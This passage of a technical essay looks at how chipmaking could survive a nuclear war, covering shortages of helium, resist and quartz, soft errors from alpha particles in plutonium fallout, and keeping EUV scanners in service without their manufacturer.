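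The helium shortage seems to have disrupted chip production less than early reports suggested. In March, industry executives said in Reuters' *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (2026) that it had begun to affect some production. In May, RANE's *How the Iran War Is Choking the World's Helium Flow* (2026) warned of sporadic shortages and rationing by July. But ten weeks into the disruption, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* reported no measurable effect on chip sales or production, though he was also judging his own forecast from March. That seems to have remained true into November, when a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no plant closures, although one of Polar's three suppliers had restricted its deliveries.

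Chipmakers got through the helium shortage mainly because they could buy elsewhere and pay more. American helium exports rose by 70%, and by July the United States was the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial-gas supplier, announced average price increases of more than 30% (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China moves to build helium reserve*), and spot prices had tripled by October (CBS News, 2026, *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*). Chipmakers could absorb these increases. GlobalFoundries, a large American contract chipmaker, expected them to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point per quarter. Chips account for only an estimated 10–15% of world helium demand (Krugel, 2026, *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*), so chipmakers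 had many other users to outbid.

Governments were less helpful. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own supply (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026), and China did the same on 10 July (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). Europe was scrambling for its share, according to Euronews (*US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze*, 2026). The United States once had a national reserve to draw on, but it finished selling that system in 2024. After a nuclear war, governments would have much stronger reasons to hoard helium.

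Stockpiles would give survivors little time. Liquid helium boils off, and Technical Review Middle East's *Helium supply crisis hits semiconductor industry amid Hormuz blockade* puts the loss at about 1% a day. TSMC recycles 80–90% of its helium. With that much recycling, a stock that would otherwise last six weeks would last 30 to 60 weeks if none boiled off, but only about 16 to 24 weeks at the 1% daily loss. Steel cylinders keep compressed helium for years, but each holds only a few cubic metres.

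Neon could also cool wafers, but it costs more than helium. Ukraine's rare gases averaged $228 a cubic metre in 2021, some five to eleven times the $21 to $42 that helium traded at in October 2026 ($600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, according to 财联社). Moses Chan, a physicist quoted by Marketplace, thinks neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium, which looks far too high. The main obstacle is volume, because chipmakers use at least 50 times as much helium as the world makes neon. Nitrogen is plentiful but conducts only about a sixth as much heat as helium. Engineers might be able to run some tools on nitrogen at lower power, but etching would be slower and every step would need new settings. If people were willing to accept that, Iyer's warning that everything would stop may be too strong. No one seems to have tried using nitrogen across a whole advanced process.

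Survivors in North America would have their own helium. Those in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan would have to import it by ship from a country with a working gas plant, and such plants are slow to repair. Qatar has said that its Ras Laffan gas complex needs at least three years to recover fully, and that repair can draw on a functioning world economy.

### Acids, fluorinated gases and photoresist

Hydrogen is the easiest of these gases to replace, since an electrolyser can split it from water and a heated palladium membrane can purify it. Fluorinated gases are harder to replace, and most start from fluorspar, a mineral that China and Mexico mine in large amounts. Chemical plants treat fluorspar with sulphuric acid to make hydrogen fluoride, then use that to make gases such as nitrogen trifluoride. Several fluorinated gases are toxic or highly reactive, and an inexperienced crew could easily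 die making them.

Hydrogen fluoride dissolved in water is hydrofluoric acid, which removes silicon oxide without attacking the silicon underneath. Producers purify the acid by distilling it repeatedly. Arsenic is especially hard to remove this way, so they first oxidise it into a form that boils at a very different temperature.

In July 2019, during a diplomatic dispute, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, some photoresists (including those for EUV) and a plastic film for displays. A licence could take up to 90 days. Shipments of hydrogen fluoride fell to nothing in August, and in 2020 the value of South Korea's imports of it from Japan was less than a fifth of the 2018 level. No Korean fab stopped. The Korean firm Soulbrain expanded its plant and was supplying very pure hydrofluoric acid by early 2020.

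Soulbrain was quick partly because it already made acid for chip and display factories. Hydrogen fluoride is also a single, known compound, so a rival can measure whether its product is good enough. Photoresist is a mixture of a polymer, a compound that releases acid when light hits it, another that stops the acid spreading too far, and a solvent, and suppliers keep the recipe secret. Chemists tune the mixture to a particular layer and scanner, and they cannot develop an EUV resist without access to EUV light. Korean companies did not replace Japan's EUV resists in those six months. Samsung reportedly turned to a plant in Belgium that was a joint venture of the Japanese supplier JSR.

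A bad batch of chemicals can do more harm than a missing one. In early 2019, TSMC found that one component of a photoresist had left an unwanted polymer on wafers at a fab in Tainan. It scrapped many of them and lost about $550 million in revenue that quarter. Survivors using a new resist would have poorer instruments, a less experienced supplier and fewer past records to compare than TSMC did.

A fab needs only small quantities of EUV resist. One that started 5,000 wafers a month, printed 20 EUV layers on each and used 2 millilitres of resist per layer would need 2,400 litres a year. A well-equipped laboratory could make that much. But fabs cannot stockpile much of it, because resist usually expires within a year even in cold storage. In the supply-cut case, EUV resist could well be the first input to run out and stop a fab outside Japan.

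### Quartz, silicon and mask blanks

Wafer makers melt polysilicon in fused quartz crucibles at just over 1,400°C. The molten silicon dissolves a little of the crucible, so impurities in the quartz end up in the crystal. Quartz whose grains contain little enough aluminium, sodium and other metals is rare, and an estimated 70 to 90% of it comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

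In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene dropped more than 60 centimetres of rain on the town. Floods cut off power, roads and the railway, and both companies stopped work. One, Sibelco, had resumed production and shipments by 10 October, and the other restarted the same month. Chipmakers reported no lost production, since crucible makers and wafer companies held enough stock to cover the gap.

The hurricane did little damage to the mines, so it is weak evidence of how the industry would manage without them. Survivors could make synthetic silica by burning silicon tetrachloride, a liquid that can be distilled to very high purity. Manufacturers already line some crucibles with synthetic silica, though it costs more. A small industry would need few crucibles. Each one usually produces a single 300 mm crystal, which can yield roughly a thousand wafers, so a fab using 5,000 wafers a month would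 need about five crucibles a month.

Polysilicon plants convert silicon metal into liquid trichlorosilane, distil it, and decompose it on hot silicon rods. A finished 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams. With generous allowance for waste, 60,000 wafers a year would take around 18 tonnes of polysilicon, and the solar industry makes well over a million tonnes a year. Most solar polysilicon is less pure than chips require, but survivors near a solar polysilicon plant could select the purest batches or distil the trichlorosilane again. Most of these plants are in China. Solar companies also grow large silicon crystals, but they do not polish wafers flat to within tens of nanometres, and a new wafer maker would probably spend most of its time learning to do that.

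EUV mask blanks would be less urgent to replace. Each is a plate of glass that barely expands with heat, coated with 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers that together reflect EUV light. A defect a few tens of nanometres wide can show up in every chip that the mask prints, so making blanks takes specialised machines for finding defects as well as for depositing the layers. But a finished mask can print many thousands of wafers, and a fab that was already producing an AI accelerator would have the masks for it. Survivors could keep making that chip without new blanks as long as the masks stayed clean. They would need new blanks to change the design or to start again at a different fab.

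### Which remedies would outlast the war

The shortages in 2019, 2022 and 2026 each hit one or two countries, while undamaged plants elsewhere raised their output and ships delivered it. A global nuclear war could remove both the plants and the ships. Money would also be less useful. In 2026, chipmakers bought helium that other industries would otherwise have had, but after a war they might be competing with hospitals for it.

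Running a fab slowly would stretch its stocks. At a tenth of normal output, a three-month supply of acid or wafers would last two and a half years. Slowing down would not help much with resist, which expires, or with liquid helium, which boils away even when unused.

Recycling would be the most resilient option, because the equipment is at the fab and reduces the amount that survivors have to make. However, the equipment has to be installed before the war. SK Hynix's neon recycling system took more than a year to develop even with every supplier available.

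A fab's shortages would depend heavily on its location. Japan makes resist, mask blanks, wafers and very pure acid, so a Japanese fab that survived along with its suppliers would at first lack little except helium and raw quartz. An American fab would have helium, quartz and polysilicon, but would be short of EUV resist and mask blanks.

### Chemicals that need chips, and chips that need chemicals

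Chemists generally use an inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometer (ICP-MS) to check whether an acid contains 10 parts per trillion of iron. The instrument sprays the sample into argon plasma at several thousand degrees, which breaks it into charged atoms, and then sorts the atoms by mass. It contains vacuum pumps, a radio-frequency generator, a sensitive detector and circuit boards full of chips. Technicians need very pure acid to clean and calibrate it. The plant that purifies the acid also uses chips in its flow controllers, pressure sensors and computers.

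The materials depend on one another as well. Hydrofluoric acid attacks glass and many metals, so plants store the purest grades in tanks lined with fluoropolymer, a plastic that chemical companies make from hydrogen fluoride. Quartz refiners wash their sand in the same acid. Wafer makers need the refined quartz, and the instruments that check the acid contain chips made from those wafers.

None of this would stop survivors at once. Instruments mostly use older chips, in small numbers, and laboratories that test drinking water, food and rocks own thousands of ICP-MS machines. One machine can check samples from several plants, and technicians can repair it with parts from other machines. The danger would come later, perhaps after ten or twenty years, if the last good instruments wore out before anyone could build new ones. Even then, survivors could work their way back using cruder methods.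 Companies sold integrated circuits, though very simple ones by today's standards, for about two decades before the first commercial ICP-MS appeared in 1983.

### What are the odds of having everything?

Suppose a leading-edge chip needs 100 inputs, each from a sole-source supplier, and each has a 95% chance of being available after a war. If those chances are independent, the probability that survivors will have all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and on average they will be missing five.

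But a war destroys suppliers by region. Suppose the 100 inputs come from five regions, 20 from each, and each region has a 95% chance of surviving intact and a 5% chance of losing everything. Each input is still 95% likely to be available, but the chance of having all of them is 0.95 to the power of 5, or 77%, compared with 0.6% if inputs were lost independently. The chance of missing 20 or more inputs is also higher, at 23% compared with about one in ten million. Losing Japan, for example, would take away resist, mask blanks and the two largest wafer makers together, along with many of the chemists who know how to replace them.

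If survivors could find a good enough substitute for four out of every five lost inputs, the chance of having any given input would rise from 95% to 99%, and the chance of having all of them, assuming their availability is independent, would rise from 0.6% to 37%. Replacing four in five seems plausible for gases and acids, where companies have switched suppliers several times, but is probably too optimistic for EUV resist and mask blanks. The 95% starting figure could also be far too high for a war that hit most industrial regions.

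A missing input is more likely to delay production than to end it, and the length of the delay depends on how many people can work on replacements. If 20 inputs each took 18 months to replace, survivors with enough chemists and instruments to work on all of them at once would need 18 months, while those who could staff only four projects at a time would need seven and a half years.

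## Keeping radioactive fallout out of chips

Survivors who found new sources of chemicals and metals would also have to check them for radioactivity. In the late 1970s, Intel's 2107 memory chips lost stored bits at random, although the chips were undamaged. Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel showed in 1978 that radiation from traces of uranium and thorium in the ceramic package caused the errors. A nuclear war would spread plutonium, which emits the same kind of radiation, over the soil and water around any surviving fab.

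### How an alpha particle flips a bit

An alpha particle is a helium nucleus that a heavy atom emits as it decays. According to Peterson's *Radiation-induced errors in memory chips*, a typical one has an energy of 5 million electronvolts (MeV) and travels about 25 micrometres through silicon. It frees one electron for every 3.6 electronvolts it loses, so it leaves about 1.4 million free electrons along its track, with a total charge of 220 femtocoulombs (fC). Peterson puts the charge needed to flip a memory bit at about 50 fC, or 0.3 million electrons. That figure suits older chips, but a fast memory cell on a leading-edge processor flips at around 1 fC.

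The cell collects only part of the freed charge. Rauch explains in *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* that the electric field around a transistor pulls electrons in, and that the particle's track briefly extends this field deeper into the silicon. If the cell collects enough charge, a stored 1 becomes a 0, or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error because the hardware is undamaged and the next write to the cell corrects the stored value.

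A sheet of paper or a few centimetres of air stops an alpha particle, so its source has to be inside the chip or almost touching it to cause an error. Fallout that settled on a server, or on the lid of a packaged chip, would flip no bits, so accelerators packaged before the war would be safe from it. Survivors making new chips would have to worry about contamination in the wiring layers, the solder bumps under the chip, and the resin that fills the gaps between the bumps. In high-bandwidth memory, contamination trapped between two of the thinned dies could also be within range of a circuit.

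Beta particles (fast electrons) and gamma rays travel much farther than alpha particles, but they release too little charge per micrometre to matter. Peterson's figure for a lightly ionising particle is 130 electrons per micrometre, while a 5 MeV alpha particle averages about 56,000.

Smaller transistors need less charge to flip, but they also collect less charge from a passing particle. Since the early 2010s, leading-edge transistors have stood in thin fins of silicon above the wafer surface. An alpha particle that crosses 50 nm of fin frees about 2,800 electrons, or 0.45 fC, and a cell can often survive that. Rauch finds that as fast on-chip memory (SRAM) shrank, its error rate per bit stayed nearly flat, with a slight fall in the newest generations he covers. The rate for main memory (DRAM) has dropped. But the number of bits has grown. Ziegler, in *Trends in Electronic Reliability*, calculates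 that the sensitivity of SRAM to cosmic rays fell about tenfold per bit over some 15 years while the number of bits per chip rose a thousandfold, which left each chip 100 times more likely to suffer an error.

### Contamination at Intel and IBM

The Intel and IBM cases both began at a supplier. Rauch reports that the Colorado plant that made Intel's ceramic packages used water from downstream of a uranium mine's waste. The packages gave off 200 to 700 alpha particles per square centimetre every 1,000 hours, and between 1% and 3% of chips had an error in that time. Even less radiation caused errors in the next generation of chips. In *Alpha-particle tracks in silicon and their effect on dynamic MOS RAM reliability*, Yaney, Nelson and Vanskike (1979) of Bell Laboratories noted errors in 16-kilobit memories from under 0.1 alpha particles per square centimetre per hour (100 per 1,000 hours).

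Nitric acid contaminated IBM's chips with radioactive polonium-210. The acid's supplier blew dust out of its empty bottles with a device that passed air over polonium to remove static charge. The device leaked, and polonium got into the acid. James Ziegler and colleagues at IBM published this account in 1996.

In January 1988, after a very similar leak, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1988) ordered 3M to stop distributing some of its air cleaners. Polonium had leaked from them at two Ashland Chemical plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, that packed chemicals for chipmakers. Both plants closed for testing and cleaning. The regulators' file, which opens with a letter from Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB, 1987), includes correspondence saying that contaminated reagents had already gone to customers, but it does not mention IBM.

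*Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories*, by O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, describes how IBM ran contaminated memory chips in Vermont and measured them again about two years later. The error rate had fallen by almost half because nearly all of the polonium-210, which has a half-life of 138 days, had decayed. Survivors could therefore store polonium-contaminated chips until they were usable, but waiting would not help with plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years.

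### What is in fallout

One becquerel (Bq) is one radioactive decay per second, and a petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion becquerels. Atmospheric weapons tests left 604 PBq of strontium-90 on the ground worldwide, according to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation. Soil measurements indicate that the tests also left about 12 PBq of plutonium, according to Radiological Assessments Corporation's *Evaluation of Background Concentrations of Plutonium in the Environment*. Strontium-90 alone therefore had about 50 times the activity of the plutonium, and fresh fallout also contains many short-lived isotopes that emit beta and gamma radiation.

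| Isotope | Radiation | Half-life | Main problem for chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | Beta, gamma | 8 days | Dose to workers in the first weeks |
| Caesium-137 | Beta, gamma | 30 years | Long-term dose to workers; false signals in sensitive detectors |
| Strontium-90 | Beta | 29 years | Workers' food and water |
| Plutonium-239 and -240 | Alpha | 24,100 and 6,560 years | Soft errors if it gets into the chip or package; very harmful to inhale |
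| Americium-241 | Alpha, weak gamma | 432 years | As plutonium; the amount grows for decades as plutonium-241 decays |

People are far more vulnerable than machines to gamma radiation from fallout. Ordinary chips usually survive a dose of 100 grays or more, while about 5 grays can kill a person. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate from fresh fallout drops to a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold. A site with a lethal 10 grays an hour one hour after the explosion would be at about 0.01 grays an hour after two weeks. An eight-hour shift outdoors would then give a worker 80 milligrays, several times what radiation workers may normally receive in a year. After another three months, the same shift would give 8 milligrays, and working behind a fab's concrete walls would reduce the dose further.

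Photoresist is a more obvious worry, because fallout once ruined another light-sensitive product. In 1945, Kodak found dark spots on unexposed X-ray film. The physicist Julian Webb traced them to the strawboard packaging, which came from a mill in Vincennes, Indiana. The mill used river water contaminated by fallout from the Trinity test in New Mexico, about 1,800 km away. The contaminant was cerium-141, a beta emitter with a half-life of about a month. After fallout from Nevada reached Kodak's home city in 1951, the US government began warning film manufacturers before tests.

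Radiation from fallout would fog photoresist much less easily than X-ray film. The film can react to about a thousandth of a gray, because developing it amplifies a tiny exposure. An EUV scanner gives the resist it exposes about a million grays. A stored bottle of resist that absorbed 100 grays, enough to kill anyone working in the storeroom, would have received a ten-thousandth of the scanner's dose, which is probably too little to have a noticeable effect.

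Gamma rays would cause stray flashes in the cameras and electron detectors used to find defects on masks, but operators could usually remove these by taking each image twice. Alpha-particle counters would be affected more, because survivors would need them to detect very weak contamination against a stronger background.

The Fukushima accident tested the risk from caesium. Renesas' Naka factory is about 120 km from the damaged reactors, and Shin-Etsu's Shirakawa plant, one of the world's main sources of wafers, is about 80 km away. Earthquake damage and power shortages determined when the two plants restarted, and neither company appears to have traced any soft errors to the accident. But the reactors released very little plutonium, so Fukushima is weak evidence on alpha emitters.

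### Following plutonium from the ground to a wafer

Chip companies buy solder and other materials graded as ultra-low-alpha. In *Challenges in Ultra-low Emissivity Alpha Particle Detection*, Gordon (2015) gives the limit as 2 alpha particles per square centimetre per 1,000 hours and expects it to tighten. A limit half as high would be 0.001 particles per square centimetre per hour, or 10 per square metre per hour. That corresponds to about 0.003 Bq per square metre if every decay sends its particle towards the circuit, so a 300 mm wafer could carry about 0.0002 Bq.

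Near New York, the tests left about 82 Bq of plutonium per square metre, nearly 30,000 times the limit. This figure comes from a 1978 model that Radiological Assessments Corporation uses only to show trends, but even with a large error the deposit would be far above the limit. A war could spread about 40 PBq, more than three times as much as the tests, if 4,000 warheads each contained 4 kg of plutonium and little of it fissioned. Neutrons would also turn some of the uranium in the weapons into plutonium. Much of the plutonium would fall near the targets. For explosions at ground level, UNSCEAR assumes that half the debris of heat-resistant elements, including plutonium, comes down close to the site and another quarter within a few thousand kilometres. Ten times the New York deposit, or 820 Bq per square metre, therefore seems a pessimistic guess for a fab far from any target.

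Wafers would collect fallout from the air inside the fab, not from the ground. The modelled concentration in surface air peaked in 1963 at 44 millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre. The modelled air and ground figures imply that fallout settles outdoors at roughly a centimetre per second. At that rate, if the air after a war held ten times the 1963 peak, a wafer left in unfiltered air for 24 hours would collect about 130 times the limit. Cleanroom filters that stop 99.999% of particles would reduce this to less than a seven-hundredth of the limit. The air could therefore be several hundred times more contaminated than assumed here before the fab had to shorten the time wafers spend exposed to air or add filters.

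The filters would become a hazard. With the intake assumed earlier for a large fab (a million cubic metres an hour through 300 filters), each filter would collect about 35 Bq of plutonium a day, or nearly 13,000 Bq in a year. A worker who inhaled several hundred becquerels would reach the usual annual dose limit. Crews would need masks and sealed bags to change the filters, and somewhere to bury the old ones.

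Fallout could also enter as dust on shoes and deliveries, but fabs already keep dust out. Ordinary soil gives off roughly 500 alpha particles per kilogram per second from natural uranium, thorium and the elements they decay into. Our pessimistic plutonium deposit would add about 600 if it all stayed in the top millimetre of soil, and about 12 once rain and ploughing had mixed it through the top 5 cm. Even if it all stayed in the top millimetre, it would take about 0.2 milligrams of dust on a wafer to reach the limit. That is more than 100,000 grains 10 micrometres across, and one grain of that size can ruin a chip even if it isn't radioactive.

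Water needs more care than air, because it carried the contamination into both Intel's packages and Kodak's film. If 820 Bq per square metre fell into a reservoir 10 metres deep and stayed in the water, each litre would hold 0.08 Bq. A wafer may be exposed to 5,000 litres of ultrapure water during manufacturing. If purification removed all but a millionth of the plutonium, that water would contain 0.0004 Bq, about twice the wafer's limit. About half of the remaining plutonium would have to stick to the wafer to reach the limit, whereas rinse water washes most impurities away. In a real reservoir, much of the plutonium would also settle into the mud. The margin is still thinner than for air, so a deep well would be a better source for a fab that has the choice.

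Chemical suppliers would have an advantage because they already remove uranium and thorium, and plutonium behaves similarly. Plutonium stays behind when they distil acids, solvents or the trichlorosilane used to make polysilicon. Refining can also greatly reduce alpha emissions from tin. Gordon measured 7,895 alpha particles per square centimetre per 1,000 hours from an uncontrolled sample and 0.33 from an ultra-low-alpha one, about 24,000 times fewer.

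### Clean stocks and slow tests

The easiest way to avoid fallout is to use material that was indoors or underground when it fell. Wafers in sealed boxes, metal in warehouses and quartz from a deep vein would contain none of it. A small stock of low-alpha solder would also supply many chips. An accelerator with 20,000 solder bumps, each 80 micrometres wide, would need about 40 milligrams of solder, so a kilogram of clean tin would be enough for about 25,000 accelerators.

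Physicists have relied on old metal before. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 that gas carried traces of fallout into the steel. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors turned to steel made before the first nuclear tests, including plates from German warships that sank at Scapa Flow in Scotland in 1919, while everyone else went on using new steel. The need for old steel shrank as the air cleared after the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests. Physicists also use lead smelted centuries ago because it has lost almost all its lead-210, an isotope in fresh lead that has a half-life of 22 years and decays into polonium-210.

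Survivors would have to test anything else, and ordinary chemical tests would not be sensitive enough. Gordon equates the industry's limit to about 0.4 parts per billion of uranium in silicon. Plutonium-239 is much more active, so about 0.02 parts per trillion would emit as many alpha particles. Fabs tolerate several hundred times that concentration, 10 parts per trillion, for ordinary metals in their acids. A limit meant to protect people would also be too loose for chips. In 1988, NRC staff drafted a limit for polonium in Ashland's reagents equivalent to about 1.5 Bq per litre. A millilitre of acid at that limit, left to dry on a wafer, would send almost 3 alpha particles an hour into the silicon, about twice what the industry's limit allows for the whole wafer.

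So the laboratory has to count alpha particles directly, which can take days to give a reliable answer, or a week or two for the cleanest materials. A wafer at our 0.001 limit emits only about 17 a day, and the best counters that Gordon describes have a background of about 5 a day. Gordon also found that laboratories' measurements of the same low-alpha sample differed by a factor of 2.2. Radon from the air leaves short-lived alpha emitters on samples, so technicians have to store samples in dry nitrogen or wait for the emitters to decay. A clean result for tin or lead may not last, because polonium can build up again over months from leftover lead-210.

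Alpha counters would therefore be worth protecting. They are far simpler than scanners, and engineers could build more of them. *Equipment refines soft-error detection in chips* (Lammers, 2002) describes counters that could already detect rates of 0.001 to 0.0005 alpha particles per square centimetre per hour.

### What contamination would cost

Soil already contained plutonium from weapons tests when the chip industry was developing, but the well-known cases of contamination involved uranium, thorium and polonium from mines, minerals and a leaking machine. This is good evidence that a fab can keep fallout from distant explosions out of its chips. After a war, fallout at similar levels would mainly add the cost of filters, protective clothing, testing and some rejected batches. The most likely failure is a lapse by one supplier, as happened at Intel and IBM.

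If some contamination got through, the chips would still work, but less reliably. One of Rauch's simulations allows a rough estimate. In one kind of SRAM, cosmic rays at sea level cause 300 errors per megabit in a billion hours, and a ceramic package that emits 30 alpha particles per square centimetre per 1,000 hours adds 1,200. If errors rise in proportion to emissions, a package at Gordon's limit of 2 would add 80, and one at ten times the limit would add 800. The total would rise from 380 to 1,100. A processor with 50 megabytes of this memory would have an error about every three months instead of every nine. Across 10,000 such processors, errors would come about every 14 minutes instead of every 40.

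Error correction can keep most of those errors from reaching the user. It usually stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. O'Gorman and colleagues report that IBM's polonium-contaminated memory caused no reliability problem in the field because the computers that used it had strong error correction.

Error correction fails when a second error hits the same 64-bit word before the computer has repaired the first. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory has 10 billion of these words. With 1,000 random errors a day and a daily sweep to repair them, two errors would hit the same word about once in 55 years. With 10,000 errors a day, this would happen about every 200 days, because the risk grows with the square of the error rate. A single particle can also upset several neighbouring cells, so designers place the bits of each word far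 apart to reduce the chance of two errors in one word.

The small circuits that hold intermediate results inside a processor are harder to protect. Rauch describes hardened versions that cut their error rate to between 1% and 20% of normal, but they need more space and power. Baumann warned in *Radiation-induced soft errors in advanced semiconductor technologies* (2005) that unchecked soft errors could cause more failures than all other mechanisms combined. Survivors should also be wary of lowering a chip's voltage to save electricity, because Ziegler shows that a cut of less than half a volt can make some memories ten times more sensitive to alpha particles.

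At a fab or packaging plant directly downwind of a ground-level explosion, some of the plutonium could arrive as concentrated specks. A speck of weapons-grade plutonium oxide one micrometre wide emits about 50 alpha particles an hour, and if it lodged in the resin under a chip, it could cause repeated errors in the same few cells. Error correction would hide some of these errors, and a long test before shipping would catch most of the affected chips. Cleaning the building well enough might take longer than moving its tools to another one, and workers could do neither until the gamma radiation had fallen.

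## Running surviving EUV machines without their manufacturer

In the toolmaker-loss case, a few fabs still have EUV scanners and the clean materials they need, but ASML or one of its sole-source suppliers is gone. The scanners would keep printing for a while. Their remaining life would depend mostly on a few parts near the light source, some of which wear out in weeks, and on whether anyone nearby could replace those parts.

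### From tin droplet to wafer

Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. An EUV scanner therefore uses mirrors instead of lenses, and pumps remove almost all the air from the light's path. ASML, IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* and van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues (2021), in *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma*, cover different parts of the process:

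1. A droplet generator forces molten tin through a nozzle into a vacuum chamber. The droplets are about 30 micrometres wide and fly at 70 metres per second, 50,000 of them every second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A carbon dioxide laser with a power of more than 20 kilowatts then turns the disc into plasma at about 500,000 degrees, which gives off EUV light.
3. The collector, a large curved mirror, gathers the light and focuses it into the scanner.
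4. Four more mirrors shape the light into a strip, about 11 cm by 1 cm, and direct it onto the mask.
5. The mask, which is itself a mirror, reflects the pattern of one chip layer. Six further mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer.
6. Two moving stages carry the mask and the wafer past the strip of light in step with each other. After each exposure, the pulses stop for a few milliseconds while the wafer moves to its next position.

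The scanner contains hydrogen at about 5 pascals, roughly a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. EUV light turns some of the hydrogen into a thin plasma that keeps the mirrors clean. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues, most of whom work at ASML, point out that the same plasma damages other materials near the beam.

Only about 2% of the light leaving the collector reaches the wafer. It reflects eleven times on the way, off four mirrors, the mask and six more mirrors. Each mirror has the same kind of layered coating as a mask blank, and even a good one reflects only about 70% of the light, which leaves 0.7 to the power of 11. A 250-watt source therefore puts about 5 watts on the wafer. The true figure is probably a little lower, because van de Kerkhof and colleagues give 50 watts at the mask, where four reflections at 70% would leave 60.

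Slight damage to the mirrors would therefore lengthen each exposure. If all eleven surfaces reflected 69% of the light instead of 70%, the wafer would receive 15% less. Newer machines have some power to spare. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports sources of more than 500 watts.

### What wears out, and who could replace it

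In the early years of EUV production, the droplet generator caused the most lost time in the light source, followed by the collector, according to SemiWiki. In the table, the droplet generator's life comes from WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) and the collector's from Bits&Chips. The other figures are rough estimates.

| Part or supply | Why it fails or runs out | Life | Replacement without ASML |
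|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | Nozzle clogs, tin runs out | Over 1,000 hours | Trained fab engineers could swap it; a good laboratory might rebuild it |
| Collector | Tin coats it | Well over a year | Trained fab engineers could swap it and perhaps clean it; only specialist firms could recoat it |
| Drive-laser parts | Windows, blowers and power supplies fail | Months to years | Industrial-laser technicians, for many parts |
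| Pellicle (film that protects the mask) | Heat and hydrogen weaken it | 10,000 wafers or more | A mask shop could fit one; very few firms could make one |
| Vacuum pumps | Bearings and seals wear | 1–5 years | Pump workshops |
| Projection mirrors | They slowly lose reflectivity | Usually as long as the machine | Zeiss only |
| Hydrogen | The scanner uses it constantly | Days to weeks of stock | Any site with an electrolyser and a purifier |

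A droplet generator that lasts 1,000 hours needs replacing after six weeks of continuous running. That lifetime was already ten times longer than in 2014, and ASML has improved the part since 2019, so generators in newer machines might last considerably longer. Survivors would have no trouble finding enough tin, because a scanner firing 50,000 droplets a second uses about 18 grams an hour, or a little over 100 kilograms in 6,000 hours. But the tin has to be extremely clean, because one particle can block the nozzle. University groups have built droplet generators for their own experiments, so making a crude one is possible, though it would be much harder to make one that runs for weeks without drifting off target.

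Hydrogen gas only partly protects the collector from tin. A higher gas pressure would stop more of the debris but also absorb more of the light, according to *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018). Tin also melts off the chamber walls and drips onto the collector, which in many machines faces upwards near the bottom of the chamber.

Estimates of the collector's life differ. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* gives a 10% loss of reflectivity after 200 billion pulses, which is 46 days of continuous firing. At that rate, a collector would have 44% of its original reflectivity after a year. Bits&Chips reports that collectors in later light sources typically run for well over a year before a swap. Some of the difference is probably real improvement, but some may be because a fab can tolerate a dimmer collector. Survivors who needed few wafers could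 tolerate one for longer than any company does today.

Swapping the collector mirror used to take 48 hours. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TWINSCAN Machine Uptime* reports 8 to 10 hours on the more modular machine that ASML introduced in 2019. ASML designs the collector to be cleaned and reused. Survivors might be able to do some of the cleaning themselves by cooling the tin deposits until they turn brittle. *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020) explores this method on test surfaces, not as a routine for a working fab.

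The laser is more likely to be repairable locally. Its German maker, TRUMPF, says it is available over 99% of the time, and factories around the world use smaller carbon dioxide lasers to cut steel. Technicians who service those would know the blowers, power supplies and gas mixture, but not how to time the pulses to hit falling tin.

A fab could do without pellicles. Light passes through a pellicle twice, so removing one that transmits 90% per pass would make the image about a quarter brighter. But particles could then land on the bare mask. In 2019 ASML was aiming for fewer than one such particle per 10,000 wafers. Survivors would need to inspect and clean their masks often without scratching them, because they could not replace a damaged mask if they had no mask blanks.

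Supplying hydrogen would mainly require electricity. If a scanner used 500 litres a minute, or about 65 kilograms a day, an electrolyser would draw about 150 kilowatts to make it, a modest addition to the megawatt the scanner already uses.

### ASML's engineers, parts and software

ASML has around 10,000 customer-support employees, according to its *Strategic report*, and many of them work inside customers' fabs. ASML's *Become a customer support engineer* divides the work into EUV, DUV and measuring equipment, and ASML's *EUV Technical Support Engineer* advertises a job in Arizona that covers only the EUV light source and its laser. A surviving fab would therefore need several specialists to keep even one scanner running. Some of the necessary people work for the chipmakers, because ASML also trains its customers' own engineers at centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

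Roughly 300 EUV machines were in the field at the end of 2025, if customers have retired very few. Published counts conflict, partly because some include machines that ASML has shipped but not yet recorded as sales. This estimate uses ASML's own numbers. Chen, summarising an ASML talk, reports 92 to 102 machines exposing wafers in the second quarter of 2021. ASML recorded sales of about 120 more by the end of 2023, then 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. LaPedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that ASML planned to make about 65 more of its standard EUV machines in 2026.

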